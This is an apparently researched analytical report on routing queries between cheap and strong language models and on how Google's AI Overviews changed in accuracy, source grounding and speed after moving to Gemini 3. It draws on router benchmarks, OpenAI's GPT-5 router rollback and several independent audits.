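RouteLLM tested routing between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that cost about a hundredth as much. On a set of 160 open-ended questions, the best router closed half the quality gap between the two models by sending 13.4% of questions to GPT-4. Random routing had to send 49% to do the same. The paper's headline saving of 3.66 times is the ratio of those percentages, so it compares the router with random routing, not with using GPT-4 for everything. The savings were much smaller on a general-knowledge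 exam (1.41 times) and a school mathematics test (1.49 times).

Even those savings needed extra training data. Routers trained only on the votes did about as well as chance on both tests, because few votes involved similar questions. Running the router cost at most 0.4% as much as a GPT-4 answer.

### Checking the cheap model's answer first

A cascade gets an answer from a cheap model, checks it, and calls a stronger model only if the answer seems inadequate. This means it doesn't have to predict anything from the question.

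In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built one of the first cascades for large language models. In one test, the system used news headlines to decide whether the price of gold was going up or down. A cheap model, GPT-J, answered first, and a small scoring model rated its answer from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.96, the system accepted the answer. Otherwise it tried a second model, accepted that answer if it scored above 0.37, and used GPT-4 if it didn't. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 alone and was slightly more accurate, because the cheap models were sometimes right when GPT-4 was wrong. Across three datasets, the cascade matched the best single model at 59% to 98% lower cost.

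The operator of a cascade pays for the cheap model's answer even when it is thrown away. With two models, a cascade saves money only if the share of cheap answers that pass the check is larger than the cheap model's price divided by the strong model's. If the strong model costs six times as much, more than one in six cheap answers has to pass, and the cost of the check raises that share further. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that small models often fail on complex tasks, and that each failure then requires a full answer from the large model.

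The quality of a cascade's answers depends on its checker. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine two models that are each right half the time, independently of each other. A router that picks between them at random is also right half the time. A cascade with a perfect checker would be right 75% of the time, because it would catch every mistake by the first model and the second would fix half of them. Real checkers let some wrong answers through. For example, a checker can confirm that an answer contains a date much more easily than it can confirm that the date is correct.

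Cascades are awkward for AI Overviews because a reader whose question goes to the strong model has to wait for both answers. Google is therefore more likely to choose the model before generating an answer. But Google may already check a draft before deciding whether to show an overview, in which case a cascade would be a smaller addition.

Google could also wait for the search results before choosing a model. If the top pages all agree, a cheap model can probably summarise them, but if they conflict, the question may need a better model. The drawback is that a model also writes the extra searches for query fan-out, so those searches may already have come from a weaker model.

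### A worked example

The average cost of answering a question with a router and two models is:

average cost = router cost + (1 − p) × cheap-model cost + p × strong-model cost

Here p is the share of questions the router sends to the strong model. The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates of Google's costs or accuracy.

Suppose the cheap model costs 1 unit per answer, the strong model costs 6, and the router costs 0.02. If the router sends 10% of questions to the strong model, the average cost is 0.02 + 0.9 + 0.6, or 1.52. That is about 50% more than using only the cheap model, and about a quarter of the cost of using only the strong one.

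Suppose one question in ten is hard. The cheap model gets 92% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while the strong model gets 96% and 80%. If only half the questions the router sends to the strong model are hard, overall accuracy is 90.0%.

Then the company releases a new model that costs 1.5 and gets 95% of easy questions and 75% of hard ones right. If the company uses this model for every question, with no router, 93.0% of all answers are right.

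| System | Average cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 1.00 | 88.8% |
| Random 10% to the strong model | 1.50 | 89.4% |
| Router, half of routed questions hard | 1.52 | 90.0% |
| Router, all routed questions hard | 1.52 | 90.8% |
| New model only | 1.50 | 93.0% |
| Router, all routed questions ones the cheap model would get wrong | 1.52 | 93.8% |
| Strong model only | 6.00 | 94.4% |

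The new model does better than the router because it improves every answer, while the router improves at most one in ten. Out of 1,000 questions, the cheap model gets more easy ones wrong (72) than hard ones (40), because there are so many more easy questions.

If the new model were more expensive, the router could be the better choice. At a price of 3 per question, the new model would roughly double the bill for three more points of accuracy, which is about 49 units for each extra correct answer. A company on a tight budget would keep the router. A company willing to spend 3 per question would still do better with the new model, because even a router that recognised every hard question would reach only 92.0% at that price. If the new model's price rose above about 4.3, that perfect router could match its accuracy for less.

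A better router could also reverse the result at the same cost, but it would have to predict which questions the cheap model will get wrong, not just which ones are hard. Even a router that judged difficulty perfectly would reach only 90.8% when p is 10%, because the cheap model would have got most of the hard questions right anyway.

Suppose the strong model gets everything right that the cheap one does and fixes half of the cheap one's mistakes, which fits the percentages above. A router that sent the strong model only questions the cheap one would get wrong would reach 93.8%. A router would tie with the new model only if the cheap model would get 84 of every 100 questions it sent to the strong model wrong, compared with 24 for the mediocre router.

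The company could also keep the mediocre router and replace the cheap model with the new one. Accuracy would rise from 93.0% to 93.3% and the cost from 1.50 to 1.97, which is about 157 units for each extra right answer, compared with 43 for the original router. A router is worth less when the default model is better, so if Gemini 3 Flash was a large improvement on its predecessor, Google had less to gain from sending overview questions to Pro.

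Hard questions often need longer answers or more thinking tokens, so the formula should use the strong model's cost on the questions it actually receives. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which the strong model costs 25 times as much per token and receives 2% of questions. Routing appears to cut costs almost 17-fold compared with using the strong model for everything, but the true reduction is 1.46-fold if those questions use 100 times as many tokens as the rest.

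### How well do routers work?

Few published routers seem able to predict whether a model will get a particular question wrong. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five sets of questions. The leading methods were nearly tied, and the best were 10 to 30 points less accurate than a perfect router, which always picks a model with the right answer if there is one. A very simple method, which finds similar past questions and uses the model that did best on them, performed about as well as the most elaborate ones. Ten times more training data, together with larger and better-tuned routers, added only 1.24 points on average.

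Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are good in general. They suggest that further progress may require information beyond the question, such as the beginning of a model's answer.

A router saves little money if it has only the cheap model's average accuracy to go on. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a case where the cheap model is right 90% of the time, but the router can't predict which questions it will get right. If the strong model is right 99% of the time and the company wants 98% accuracy overall, the router has to send almost 89% of questions to the strong model. Even if the strong model costs 25 times as much, routing saves only about a tenth of the cost.

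Some routers do better than this. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on a shared set of questions. In the tests that considered cost, the best router matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the best single model, for 31.7% less money. Several others, including FrugalGPT, could not match its accuracy. FrugalGPT had saved up to 98% in 2023. It probably did worse here because the original version learned each narrow task separately, while the new test mixed mathematics, coding, general knowledge and more.

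In another part of the study, routers chose among 20 small models of similar size. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes averages of 68.0% for the best single model, 71.9% for the best router and 91.6% for a perfect router. Choosing the right model every time would therefore gain 23.6 percentage points over the best single model, but the best router gained only 3.9.

Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. None beat a system that chose at random between two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's much more expensive Opus 5, for the same total cost. The routers scored from 1 point lower, which is within the margin of error, to more than 10 points lower.

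Many of the routers sent nearly all questions from the same source to the same model, regardless of difficulty. In five settings, they also tended to send questions with short answers to the more expensive models, even though questions with long answers were usually harder. Using a more expensive model adds little to the cost of a short answer, so a router that maximises accuracy per dollar can learn to send short-answer questions to those models.

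Wang and colleagues then built a router without these faults, but it too was no more accurate than random choice. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so any router could add little benefit.

This result is probably the most relevant of these to AI Overviews, because it also involves a Flash model as the cheap option. But it concerns a later Flash model and is based on exam-style questions in English, which are quite different from searches where the model reads web pages first. Google also has far more data than any of these researchers, including what people click on and whether they search again, so its router could be much better than the ones they tested.

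### Routing errors and short queries

A router can err by under-routing, which leaves a question with the cheap model when the strong one would have given a better answer, or by over-routing, which spends money on the strong model when the cheap one would have done just as well.

For every 1,000 questions, the mediocre router in the invented example leaves 50 hard ones with the cheap model, which gets about 10 more of them wrong than the strong model would. It also sends 50 easy ones to the strong model, spending 250 extra units to fix about two answers. The company can see over-routing on its bill, but it has to check the answers to discover under-routing, and by then some readers will have believed the wrong ones.

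Average accuracy can also hide where the mistakes fall. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cheap model that is right 99% of the time but wrong on every question about a particular kind of drug interaction. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would see no reason to route anything. This is a good reason for fixed rules on high-risk topics.

Routers can also go out of date. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) lists this as a common failure, along with questions that differ from the training data. When Google replaces the cheap model, the router may still predict the old model's mistakes. Ong and colleagues found that their routers worked well with new pairs of models without retraining, but they tested this only on the 160 open-ended questions.

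Search queries are especially hard to grade for difficulty because they are so short. Elbakoury and colleagues warn against judging difficulty by length and give the example "Is this contract valid?", which is four words long and may need a lawyer. Many searches give even less information. Someone who types "mercury levels" could want a fact about fish, a thermometer or a blood test, and only the blood test is likely to need much care. RouteLLM's training data left out questions shorter than 16 characters, which would exclude "mercury levels".

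The difficulty of a search also depends on what is on the web. A two-word query can be easy if good pages answer it directly and hard if the pages contradict each other, but the query looks the same either way. More training data may not help much. Wang and colleagues found that using ten times as much data did not improve their difficulty predictions on unfamiliar types of question, and they suspect there is a limit to how well difficulty can be predicted from the question alone. The longer questions people ask in AI Mode should be easier to judge.

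Users can notice routing even when each answer is acceptable. Two versions of the same question may fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so that one gets a quick, brief answer and the other a slower, more careful one. When the models are nearly tied, a small error in the router's score is enough to cause this. OpenAI seems to regard such differences as a problem in ChatGPT. It said in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that it was making its quick and its more thoughtful answers more alike in tone and behaviour, so that moving between them would not feel like switching modes. People reading an AI Overview may notice less, since they usually see one answer and don't know which model wrote it.

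### What happened to OpenAI's router

OpenAI put a router in front of far more people than any of these studies did. It launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about three months before Google announced its plan for Gemini 3. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI promised that users would no longer need to choose the "right" model for a task. A fast model answered most questions, and the router sent harder ones to a slower reasoning model called GPT-5 Thinking.

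According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose a model based on the type of conversation, how complex the question was, whether the answer needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on measured correctness, which answers people preferred, and when they switched models themselves. OpenAI said it planned to combine everything into a single model "in the near future".

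Users objected within days, Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. OpenAI responded by adding a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected most people to want Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

Over the following year, OpenAI withdrew automatic routing in stages. On 11 December 2025, it removed the feature from the free plan and from Go, its cheapest subscription, so those users got the fast model unless they selected Thinking, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). In March 2026, OpenAI made automatic switching an optional setting for paying users, according to Devicebase's copy of the announcement, *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). On 14 September, OpenAI retired it for the Plus and Pro plans too, though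 ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons.

OpenAI said that it made the December change "to maximize choice". *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a short summary that appears to draw on reporting by WIRED, gives a more commercial explanation. It says the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but had hurt the number of daily ChatGPT users, because people preferred speed to better answers. If 7% was the share of questions, the invented prices above would imply that the average cost of an answer rose by about 30%.

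The summary is second-hand, but OpenAI's own notes support the part about speed. In January 2026, the company shortened the default thinking time for paying users because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argued that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reported another complaint, that many users could not tell why they got a particular model.

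OpenAI has partly replaced routing with models that adjust their own effort. GPT-5.1's fast version, released in November 2025, could do a little reasoning on tougher questions. Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to start answering while still thinking, so a hard question no longer has to delay the first words for long. Google may do something similar in AI Overviews if, as Whitwam reported, it varies how much Gemini 3 Flash thinks.

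OpenAI's experience doesn't show that Google should drop its router, because people who lost automatic switching in ChatGPT could still select a reasoning model from a menu. AI Overviews have no such menu, so without a router or a model that adjusts its own effort, every question would be handled the same way. But if chatbot users disliked waiting for better answers, people scanning a results page will probably dislike it more, so Google has reason to send only a small share of questions to a slower model.

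## Did AI Overviews become more accurate?

AI Overviews probably became somewhat more accurate on short factual questions after Google moved them to Gemini 3, but the pages they linked to supported them less well. The best evidence is a test that the AI start-up Oumi ran for The New York Times, in which 85% of overviews were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google often changes other parts of Search, so the new model may not explain all of the improvement. Researchers have also audited overviews about health, parenting and trending topics, but none of them asked Google the same questions before and after the change.

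### What Oumi tested

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI built to measure how well language models answer short factual questions. SimpleQA contains 4,326 questions, each with one agreed answer, such as a year or a name.

Webb (2026) explains the method in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Software searched Google for each question, took a screenshot of the overview and downloaded the pages it linked to. If no overview appeared, it tried again several times, waiting a minute before each attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared each overview with the benchmark's answer, and Oumi's HallOumi++ model checked whether the linked sources supported each claim.

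Oumi's test was smaller than press reports of 4,326 searches suggested. Oumi kept an overview only if every link pointed to a particular passage and the software could find that passage. In February, 1,609 overviews qualified, and about 91% of them were correct. Only 158 questions produced a usable overview in both rounds.

| Result on the 158 shared questions | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
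| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

In Webb's figures, 37% of all 158 answers were correct but "ungrounded" in October, and 56% were in February. Search Engine Land and other outlets reported these percentages as shares of the correct answers only, which would be about 42% and 60%. The ungrounded share rises by either measure, but the trend is based on 158 questions, not several thousand.

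The five-point gain in accuracy amounts to about eight more correct answers out of 158, so chance matters. If Oumi had used different questions in each round, the margin of error on the difference would be about six points, and there might have been no real change. Oumi used the same questions twice, which usually narrows the margin, but how much depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which Webb doesn't report. Popular Science's *Study* noted that repeating a search may turn a wrong overview into a right one, so a few of the 158 answers would probably have changed even with the same model.

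The fall in fully supported answers is harder to attribute to chance. It was about 22 questions, or 14 percentage points, which is larger than its margin of error of roughly 11 points, calculated the same way.

The larger samples also suggest that accuracy improved. Webb gives no total for October, but if the two sets overlapped only by chance, 158 shared questions would imply about 425 usable overviews in that round. Chance would not usually produce a six-point gain between groups of 425 and 1,609, but those groups contain largely different questions. The shared questions were also a little easier, since overviews got 89% and then 94% of them right.

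The errors that the Times published had different causes. In two cases, the search found the right page but the model got the answer wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found the right tourism site but misread it, naming the Neuse River instead of the Little River. Google also found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's page listing the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but told the user there was no record of his induction. When asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google relied on poor sources, namely a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information, and answered 1987 instead of 1986.

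Social media can't account for many of the errors. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited of the 5,380 sources in the test, but Facebook appeared only slightly more often in wrong answers (7%) than in correct ones (5%).

### Google's objections and Oumi's reply

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes". He said that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and doesn't reflect what people search for on Google.

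Mistakes in the benchmark would lower the score in both rounds. If 3% of its answers were wrong, a perfect system would score about 97% each time. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the 85% and 91% scores than on the gain between them.

According to Webb, Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, a version it built with fact-checked answers to about a quarter of the original questions. Webb replied that Gemini models score within about 3% on the two versions, and asked whether Oumi should have to grade Google's product with Google's own test. That reply is incomplete, because Oumi's searches included the questions in Google's version, and it could have reported those results separately.

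The complaint about realism is fair. The Decoder explains that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model got wrong when OpenAI was selecting them, which makes it harder than a typical search. OpenAI also designed it for models without internet access, whereas Google can look up the answers. Neither fact explains why the score rose between October and February.

Critics also asked how one AI can reliably grade another. Webb replied that every measurement has some error, that using a language model as a judge is common practice, including at Google, and that people at Oumi had checked a sample by hand. On 25 accurate overviews, a small sample for a claim about thousands, HallOumi made one kind of mistake about 3% of the time and did not make the opposite kind.

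A later comparison suggests that HallOumi can be too strict. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested the public version of the model against human coders on 100 statements from health overviews. The model and the coders agreed on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the coders found support where HallOumi had found none. Oumi's analysis for the Times used a newer version of the model, which may do better.

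A grader that is equally strict in both rounds wouldn't cause a decline on its own. It might cause one if, for example, Gemini 3 paraphrases more freely than the older models and HallOumi tends to reject paraphrases, but there is no direct evidence of this.

Oumi also couldn't see what Google had given the model to read, a problem no grader could fix. It assumed that Gemini worked from the linked passages and each page's title and address. Webb acknowledges that the model may also have used other parts of those pages, or pages that the overview didn't link to. Some claims that Oumi counted as unsupported may have had support elsewhere on the linked pages.

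### How a correct answer can lack support

If Google had given the right year for the Bob Marley museum but linked only to pages that don't mention a year, the answer would have been correct but ungrounded, meaning readers could not have confirmed it from those pages.

The year might have come from the model's training data, a page the model didn't link to, or the Knowledge Graph. Google looks for some of the links while the model is still writing, so it may attach a page on the right subject that wasn't used to write the answer.

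Oumi also used a strict definition of "ungrounded", which counted a whole overview as ungrounded if a single detail was unsupported. An overview that gave the right year with a good source would fail if it added the museum's street address and its sources didn't include it. Some coverage didn't make this clear. For example, *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) described the ungrounded overviews as citing sources that didn't support their claims, which suggests that the main answer lacked a source.

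The measure of correctness was lenient because it covered only the answer to the question asked. Search Engine Land mentions an overview that gave the right age at death for the baseball pitcher Dick Drago but the wrong date. If the question was about his age, the overview counted as correct.

Longer overviews do worse under the strict definition. If each claim independently has an 80% chance of being supported by the sources, an overview with two claims has a 64% chance of being fully supported, and one with four claims has a 41% chance. Oumi's February overviews averaged three claims, and the sources supported 67% of all claims. Webb gives neither figure for October, so longer overviews from Gemini 3 could explain part of the decline.

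#### When the model knows more

A model that learned more in training can also produce more ungrounded answers. Suppose the pages Google retrieves answer 70 out of 100 questions. A model that uses those pages correctly gets 70 right with support, and has to answer the other 30 from its training alone. If it gets nine of those right, it has 79 correct answers, of which 11% are ungrounded. A newer model that uses the pages equally well but gets 21 of the other 30 right has 91 correct answers, but its grounding score is worse because 23% of them are ungrounded.

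Gemini 3 seems to have better factual recall than Gemini 2.5. In Google's published results, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 72% of SimpleQA Verified correctly without searching, compared with a little over half for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller Flash model improved far more, from less than a third with Gemini 2.5 to about two thirds with Gemini 3. Flash probably wrote most overviews, so the larger improvement is likely the relevant one, though the customised model in Search may differ.

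But better recall can't explain most of what Oumi found. The number of supported answers stays at 70 in the invented example, but it fell on Oumi's shared questions. Correct answers with an unsupported claim rose by 19 points, and on balance, at most five of those points came from questions that the overviews used to get wrong. The other 14 came from answers that used to have full support. So Gemini 3 was probably also adding more details from memory, failing to use available sources, or linking to less suitable pages. Webb also mentions the possibility that models that think before answering hallucinate more often.

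A model can also reduce its errors by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Gemini 3 seems to have been weak at this. The Decoder reports that its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower in tests by the company Artificial Analysis. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. The comparison doesn't show whether Gemini 3 was better or worse than Gemini 2.5. In an overview, a model that rarely declines is more likely to fill a gap in its sources with a guess. If the model has learned more facts in training, more of those guesses will be right, but the links won't support them.

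Few readers would notice a change in accuracy. Chandler cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people who saw an overview clicked one of its links only 1% of the time.

### From a benchmark to billions of searches

Going from 85% to 91% accuracy on SimpleQA cuts wrong answers from 150,000 to 90,000 per million questions. That 40% reduction is large for one change of model. At the rates on the shared questions, there would be 50,000 fewer wrong answers per million, but also 140,000 fewer answers that are both correct and fully supported.

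Several articles used the error rate to estimate how many inaccurate overviews Google Search produces. Chandler started with 5 trillion searches a year, assumed that half produce an overview and that 9% of overviews are wrong, and arrived at 225 billion inaccurate overviews a year, or about 616 million a day.

The assumption that half of searches produce an overview is shaky. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found overviews for 51.5% of 5,000 queries that people had typed into a search engine, but *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found them for only 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries. With the lower figure, Chandler's total falls to about 62 billion.

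The 9% is a bigger problem, because it comes from questions chosen for being difficult. If 5% of overviews answered questions as hard as SimpleQA's, and 9% of those were wrong but 1% of the rest were, the overall error rate would be 1.4%. The 5% and 1% are invented, but the example shows how much the error rate depends on the mix of questions.

Oumi's retries make the sample even less typical. When Google showed no overview on the first attempt, Oumi's software tried again, but an ordinary user would probably have seen no overview.

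But the true rate could be 9% or higher. SimpleQA has no questions about whether to see a doctor or which of two treatments is safer. Such questions often have no single short answer, and an overview can mislead by leaving something out.

The Decoder points out that people also find wrong information on ordinary websites. Oumi did not test how often someone would have got the right answer by reading the normal search results, so its error rate doesn't show whether AI Overviews leave people better or worse informed.

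### Audits of health, news and trending topics

Two groups of researchers studied overviews in 2025, before Gemini 3 became the default. In the earlier audit, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) searched for 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy on 8 and 9 April 2025, more than nine months before the change. Overviews appeared for 84% of the questions.

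On 322 results pages, Google showed both an overview and a featured snippet, a passage that it copies from a single web page. People who compared the two found conflicts on 32% of those pages. Most conflicts were over numbers, such as how long something lasts, and fewer than 2% of the pairs gave directly opposite answers. The snippet could have been wrong instead of the overview, so the 32% isn't an error rate for overviews. More worryingly, 89% of the overviews didn't suggest talking to a doctor or other professional, although some of the questions were too harmless to need it.

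Grossman and colleagues collected results for 11,500 queries on 7 and 8 December 2025, seven weeks before the change. They studied the overviews' sources and didn't grade the answers. When they ran the same query twice, the sources behind the overviews changed more than the ordinary search results, so testing each question only once will introduce some random variation.

The other audits came after the change. Xu and colleagues collected their queries from Google's list of trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, starting about six weeks after Gemini 3 became the default. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the full text of the linked pages. It found that the pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7% were about subjects the pages didn't cover, 2.7% were contradicted by a page, and for the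 remaining 1.4% the pages contradicted one another.

Even so, only 42% of the overviews had support for every claim. That is close to Oumi's 39% for February, although Oumi found support for far fewer individual claims. Much of the reason is that Xu and colleagues divided a typical overview into about 13 claims, while Oumi divided it into three. The share of "fully grounded" overviews therefore means little unless we also know how many claims they contain.

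The 11% of claims without support may be too high. Xu and colleagues couldn't read social media posts, and if those posts supported every claim that might have come from them, the figure would drop to about 5%. Weather forecasts were also hard to check because the linked pages had often changed by the time the researchers downloaded them. But people who checked the grader found that it had never rejected a well-supported claim in a sample of 100, and that both of its mistakes overstated the support for a claim.

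Agnoli and colleagues tested 3,611 health questions from 16 to 18 September 2026, nearly eight months after the change. By then, Google may have replaced Gemini 3 in ordinary overviews without announcing it. Sources supported 47% of the claims that HallOumi could check, or about 57% after correcting for HallOumi's strictness. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no link. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the linked pages recommended.

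The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which doctors list what a good answer should include and which mistakes it should avoid. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the overviews, which earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing information, not false statements. But on questions where doctors had warned of a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22% of the overviews contained one. For emergencies, the overviews recommended care with the right urgency in 95% of cases.

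These scores are probably harsh. The doctors wrote their criteria for chatbots, which give longer answers, and the average question was 44 words long. But the main conclusions held when Agnoli and colleagues looked only at shorter questions.

Agnoli and colleagues also found almost no relationship between an overview's grounding and its clinical score. Overviews without links scored 40% on accuracy and completeness combined, and those with links scored 39%. They offer three possible explanations: the web pages may be out of date or incomplete, Gemini may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or Google may look for matching links after the model has written its answer. Finding out would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without search.

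There is less evidence on news and politics. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The test used queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. There was no earlier round of the test, so it can't show whether the summaries have become more accurate.

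The three checks of grounding since January give very different results.

| Audit | Date in 2026 | Questions | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, as reported by Webb | February | Short factual questions | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | March and April | Trending searches | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September | Long health questions | 47%, or about 57% corrected |

The audits in this table aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that accuracy improved in spring and then collapsed. Their results differ even on the same subject. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims, more than for any other topic. But they had only 74 health overviews, all for trending searches, and they used a different grader that could read whole pages. If someone had tested trending health searches before January and long medical questions afterwards, Gemini 3 would have seemed to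 make AI Overviews much less accurate.

### Was Gemini 3 the cause?

Oumi's comparison avoids that problem because it used the same method in both rounds. But it can't separate the effect of the new model from the effects of other changes Google may have made between October and February.

Google can make the overviews users see more accurate by showing fewer bad ones. Hu and colleagues found 157 hidden overviews in the code of results pages, so in April 2025, at least, Google sometimes generated an overview before deciding not to show it. About 16% of the hidden overviews had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones. The hidden overviews agreed with the featured snippet 31% of the time, compared with 67% for the visible ones.

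If Google hid more weak drafts in February than in October, the remaining overviews would have looked more accurate even with the old model. Comparing answers to the same 158 questions only partly addresses this, because Google could have hidden a bad answer to one of them and then shown a better one when Oumi's software tried again.

The sources may have changed as well. Google updates its index constantly. Xu and colleagues found that about 30% of the websites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, so Google could change what the model reads without much visible effect on the ordinary results. A better model might also write better fan-out searches, in which case the resulting gain in accuracy would still come from the model.

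The score may also have risen because SimpleQA is public. OpenAI published it in 2024, so a newer model is more likely to have been trained on its questions and answers, and the web pages that Google searches could include copies. Either would raise the score on SimpleQA more than the accuracy of answers to new questions.

The accuracy ordinary users see also depends on which questions get overviews. Suppose Google shows overviews for 100 easy questions and 95 are right. It then improves the model, which gets 96 of those right, and starts showing overviews for 50 harder questions, of which 40 are right. Average accuracy has fallen from 95% to 91%, even though the new model answers each kind of question at least as well as the old one would have. Google may well have expanded overviews in this way. In December, Grossman and colleagues got overviews for 8.1% of trending queries, and the following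 spring Xu and colleagues got them for 13.7%, though their samples and methods differed.

A controlled test would give the old and new models the same questions and retrieved pages on the same day, repeat each question several times, and have people grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Google could easily do this, and presumably did something like it before changing the default, but it hasn't published any results. Outsiders can no longer run this test on AI Overviews because they can't make Google use the old model.

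Oumi's results contain one clue that the model mattered. Accuracy rose, but the overviews had less support from their sources. If better search had caused most of the improvement, support should have risen too. A model with more knowledge from training, and more reliance on it, would produce this combination, and Gemini 3 Flash has far more of that knowledge than its predecessor did. A change in how Google chooses links could also explain the fall in support, but not the gain in accuracy.

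## Did the change make AI Overviews faster or slower?

Neither Google nor anyone else seems to have published response times for AI Overviews from before and after 27 January 2026, so any answer is an estimate. Tests of the models Google offers developers suggest that easy questions took about as long to answer with Gemini 3 as before, give or take half a second. Answers to hard questions could have become several seconds slower or faster, depending on how much thinking Google allowed each model.

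### Where the time goes

The wait for a complete overview has three parts:

total time = time before generation + time to first token + output tokens ÷ output speed

Before generating an overview, Google has to search the web and may also run a router. The router probably adds very little time, because a small classifier only has to read a short query, and Google could run it during the searches. An ordinary search takes a fraction of a second. Fan-out takes longer, because a model has to write the extra searches before Google can run them.

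Gemini 3 may write more of those searches than Gemini 2.5. *Initial Research* describes a test that the marketing agency Seer Interactive ran the week Gemini 3 launched. Seer sent the model 501 questions through Google's API, the interface developers pay to use. Gemini 3 wrote an average of 10.7 searches per question, ranging from 3 to 28. Seer's average for Gemini 2.5 was 6.01.

Seer tested the model, not AI Overviews. It forced the model to use Google Search for every question, and many of the questions were ones that interested its clients, such as where a large company can find help with search marketing. The only Gemini 3 model on sale that week was Pro. Todorovic's "perhaps a few fan outs" suggests that overviews involve fewer searches, and Google could also cap the number.

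Even the full increase would add little time. The searches in Seer's test averaged 6.7 words, so 4.7 more searches come to about 31 words, or roughly 40 tokens, which Gemini 3 Flash can write in 0.2 seconds. Google also has to wait for the slowest search. If one search in 100 is unusually slow, the chance of getting at least one slow search is about 6% with six searches and about 10% with eleven.

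Time to first token here means the time until the first word of the visible answer appears. The model first processes all the words in the question and the retrieved text in parallel, which is much faster than generating text, though longer input still takes more time. It then generates any thinking tokens before starting the answer.

### A worked example

Artificial Analysis, a testing company, times models through Google's API. Its pages *Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Non-reasoning)* and *Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Reasoning)* cover the same model with thinking off and on. The speeds for the other two models in this example come from Dataconomy's *Gemini 2.5 Flash (Reasoning)* and *Gemini 3 Pro Preview (low)*, which republish Artificial Analysis data.

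Suppose the overview is 150 tokens long and Google needs half a second before generation starts. Both of those numbers are invented.

| Model | Time to first token | Output speed (tokens per second) | Time to write 150 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 11.30 s | 233 | 0.6 s | 12.4 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no thinking | 0.89 s | 212 | 0.7 s | 2.1 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 5.67 s | 212 | 0.7 s | 6.9 s |
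| Gemini 3 Pro, low thinking | 3.89 s | 118 | 1.3 s | 5.7 s |

Gemini 2.5 Flash generates text the fastest but takes the longest to finish. Gemini 3 Pro generates text at little more than half the speed of Gemini 3 Flash, but at a low thinking level it finishes more than a second sooner than Gemini 3 Flash with thinking on. Turning on thinking in Gemini 3 Flash adds 4.8 seconds, enough time to generate about 1,000 tokens.

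Thinking delays the first token even on a small model. Artificial Analysis measured the time to first token for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is smaller and cheaper than Flash, at 0.28 seconds with thinking off and 11.16 seconds with thinking on.

In the example, Gemini 3 Flash looks much faster than Gemini 2.5 Flash when both have reasoning on, and a closer comparison supports this. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 2.5 Flash (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 10.78 seconds to the first answer token through Google AI Studio, one of two services on which Google offers the model. The equivalent Artificial Analysis page for Gemini 3 Flash lists 4.25 seconds.

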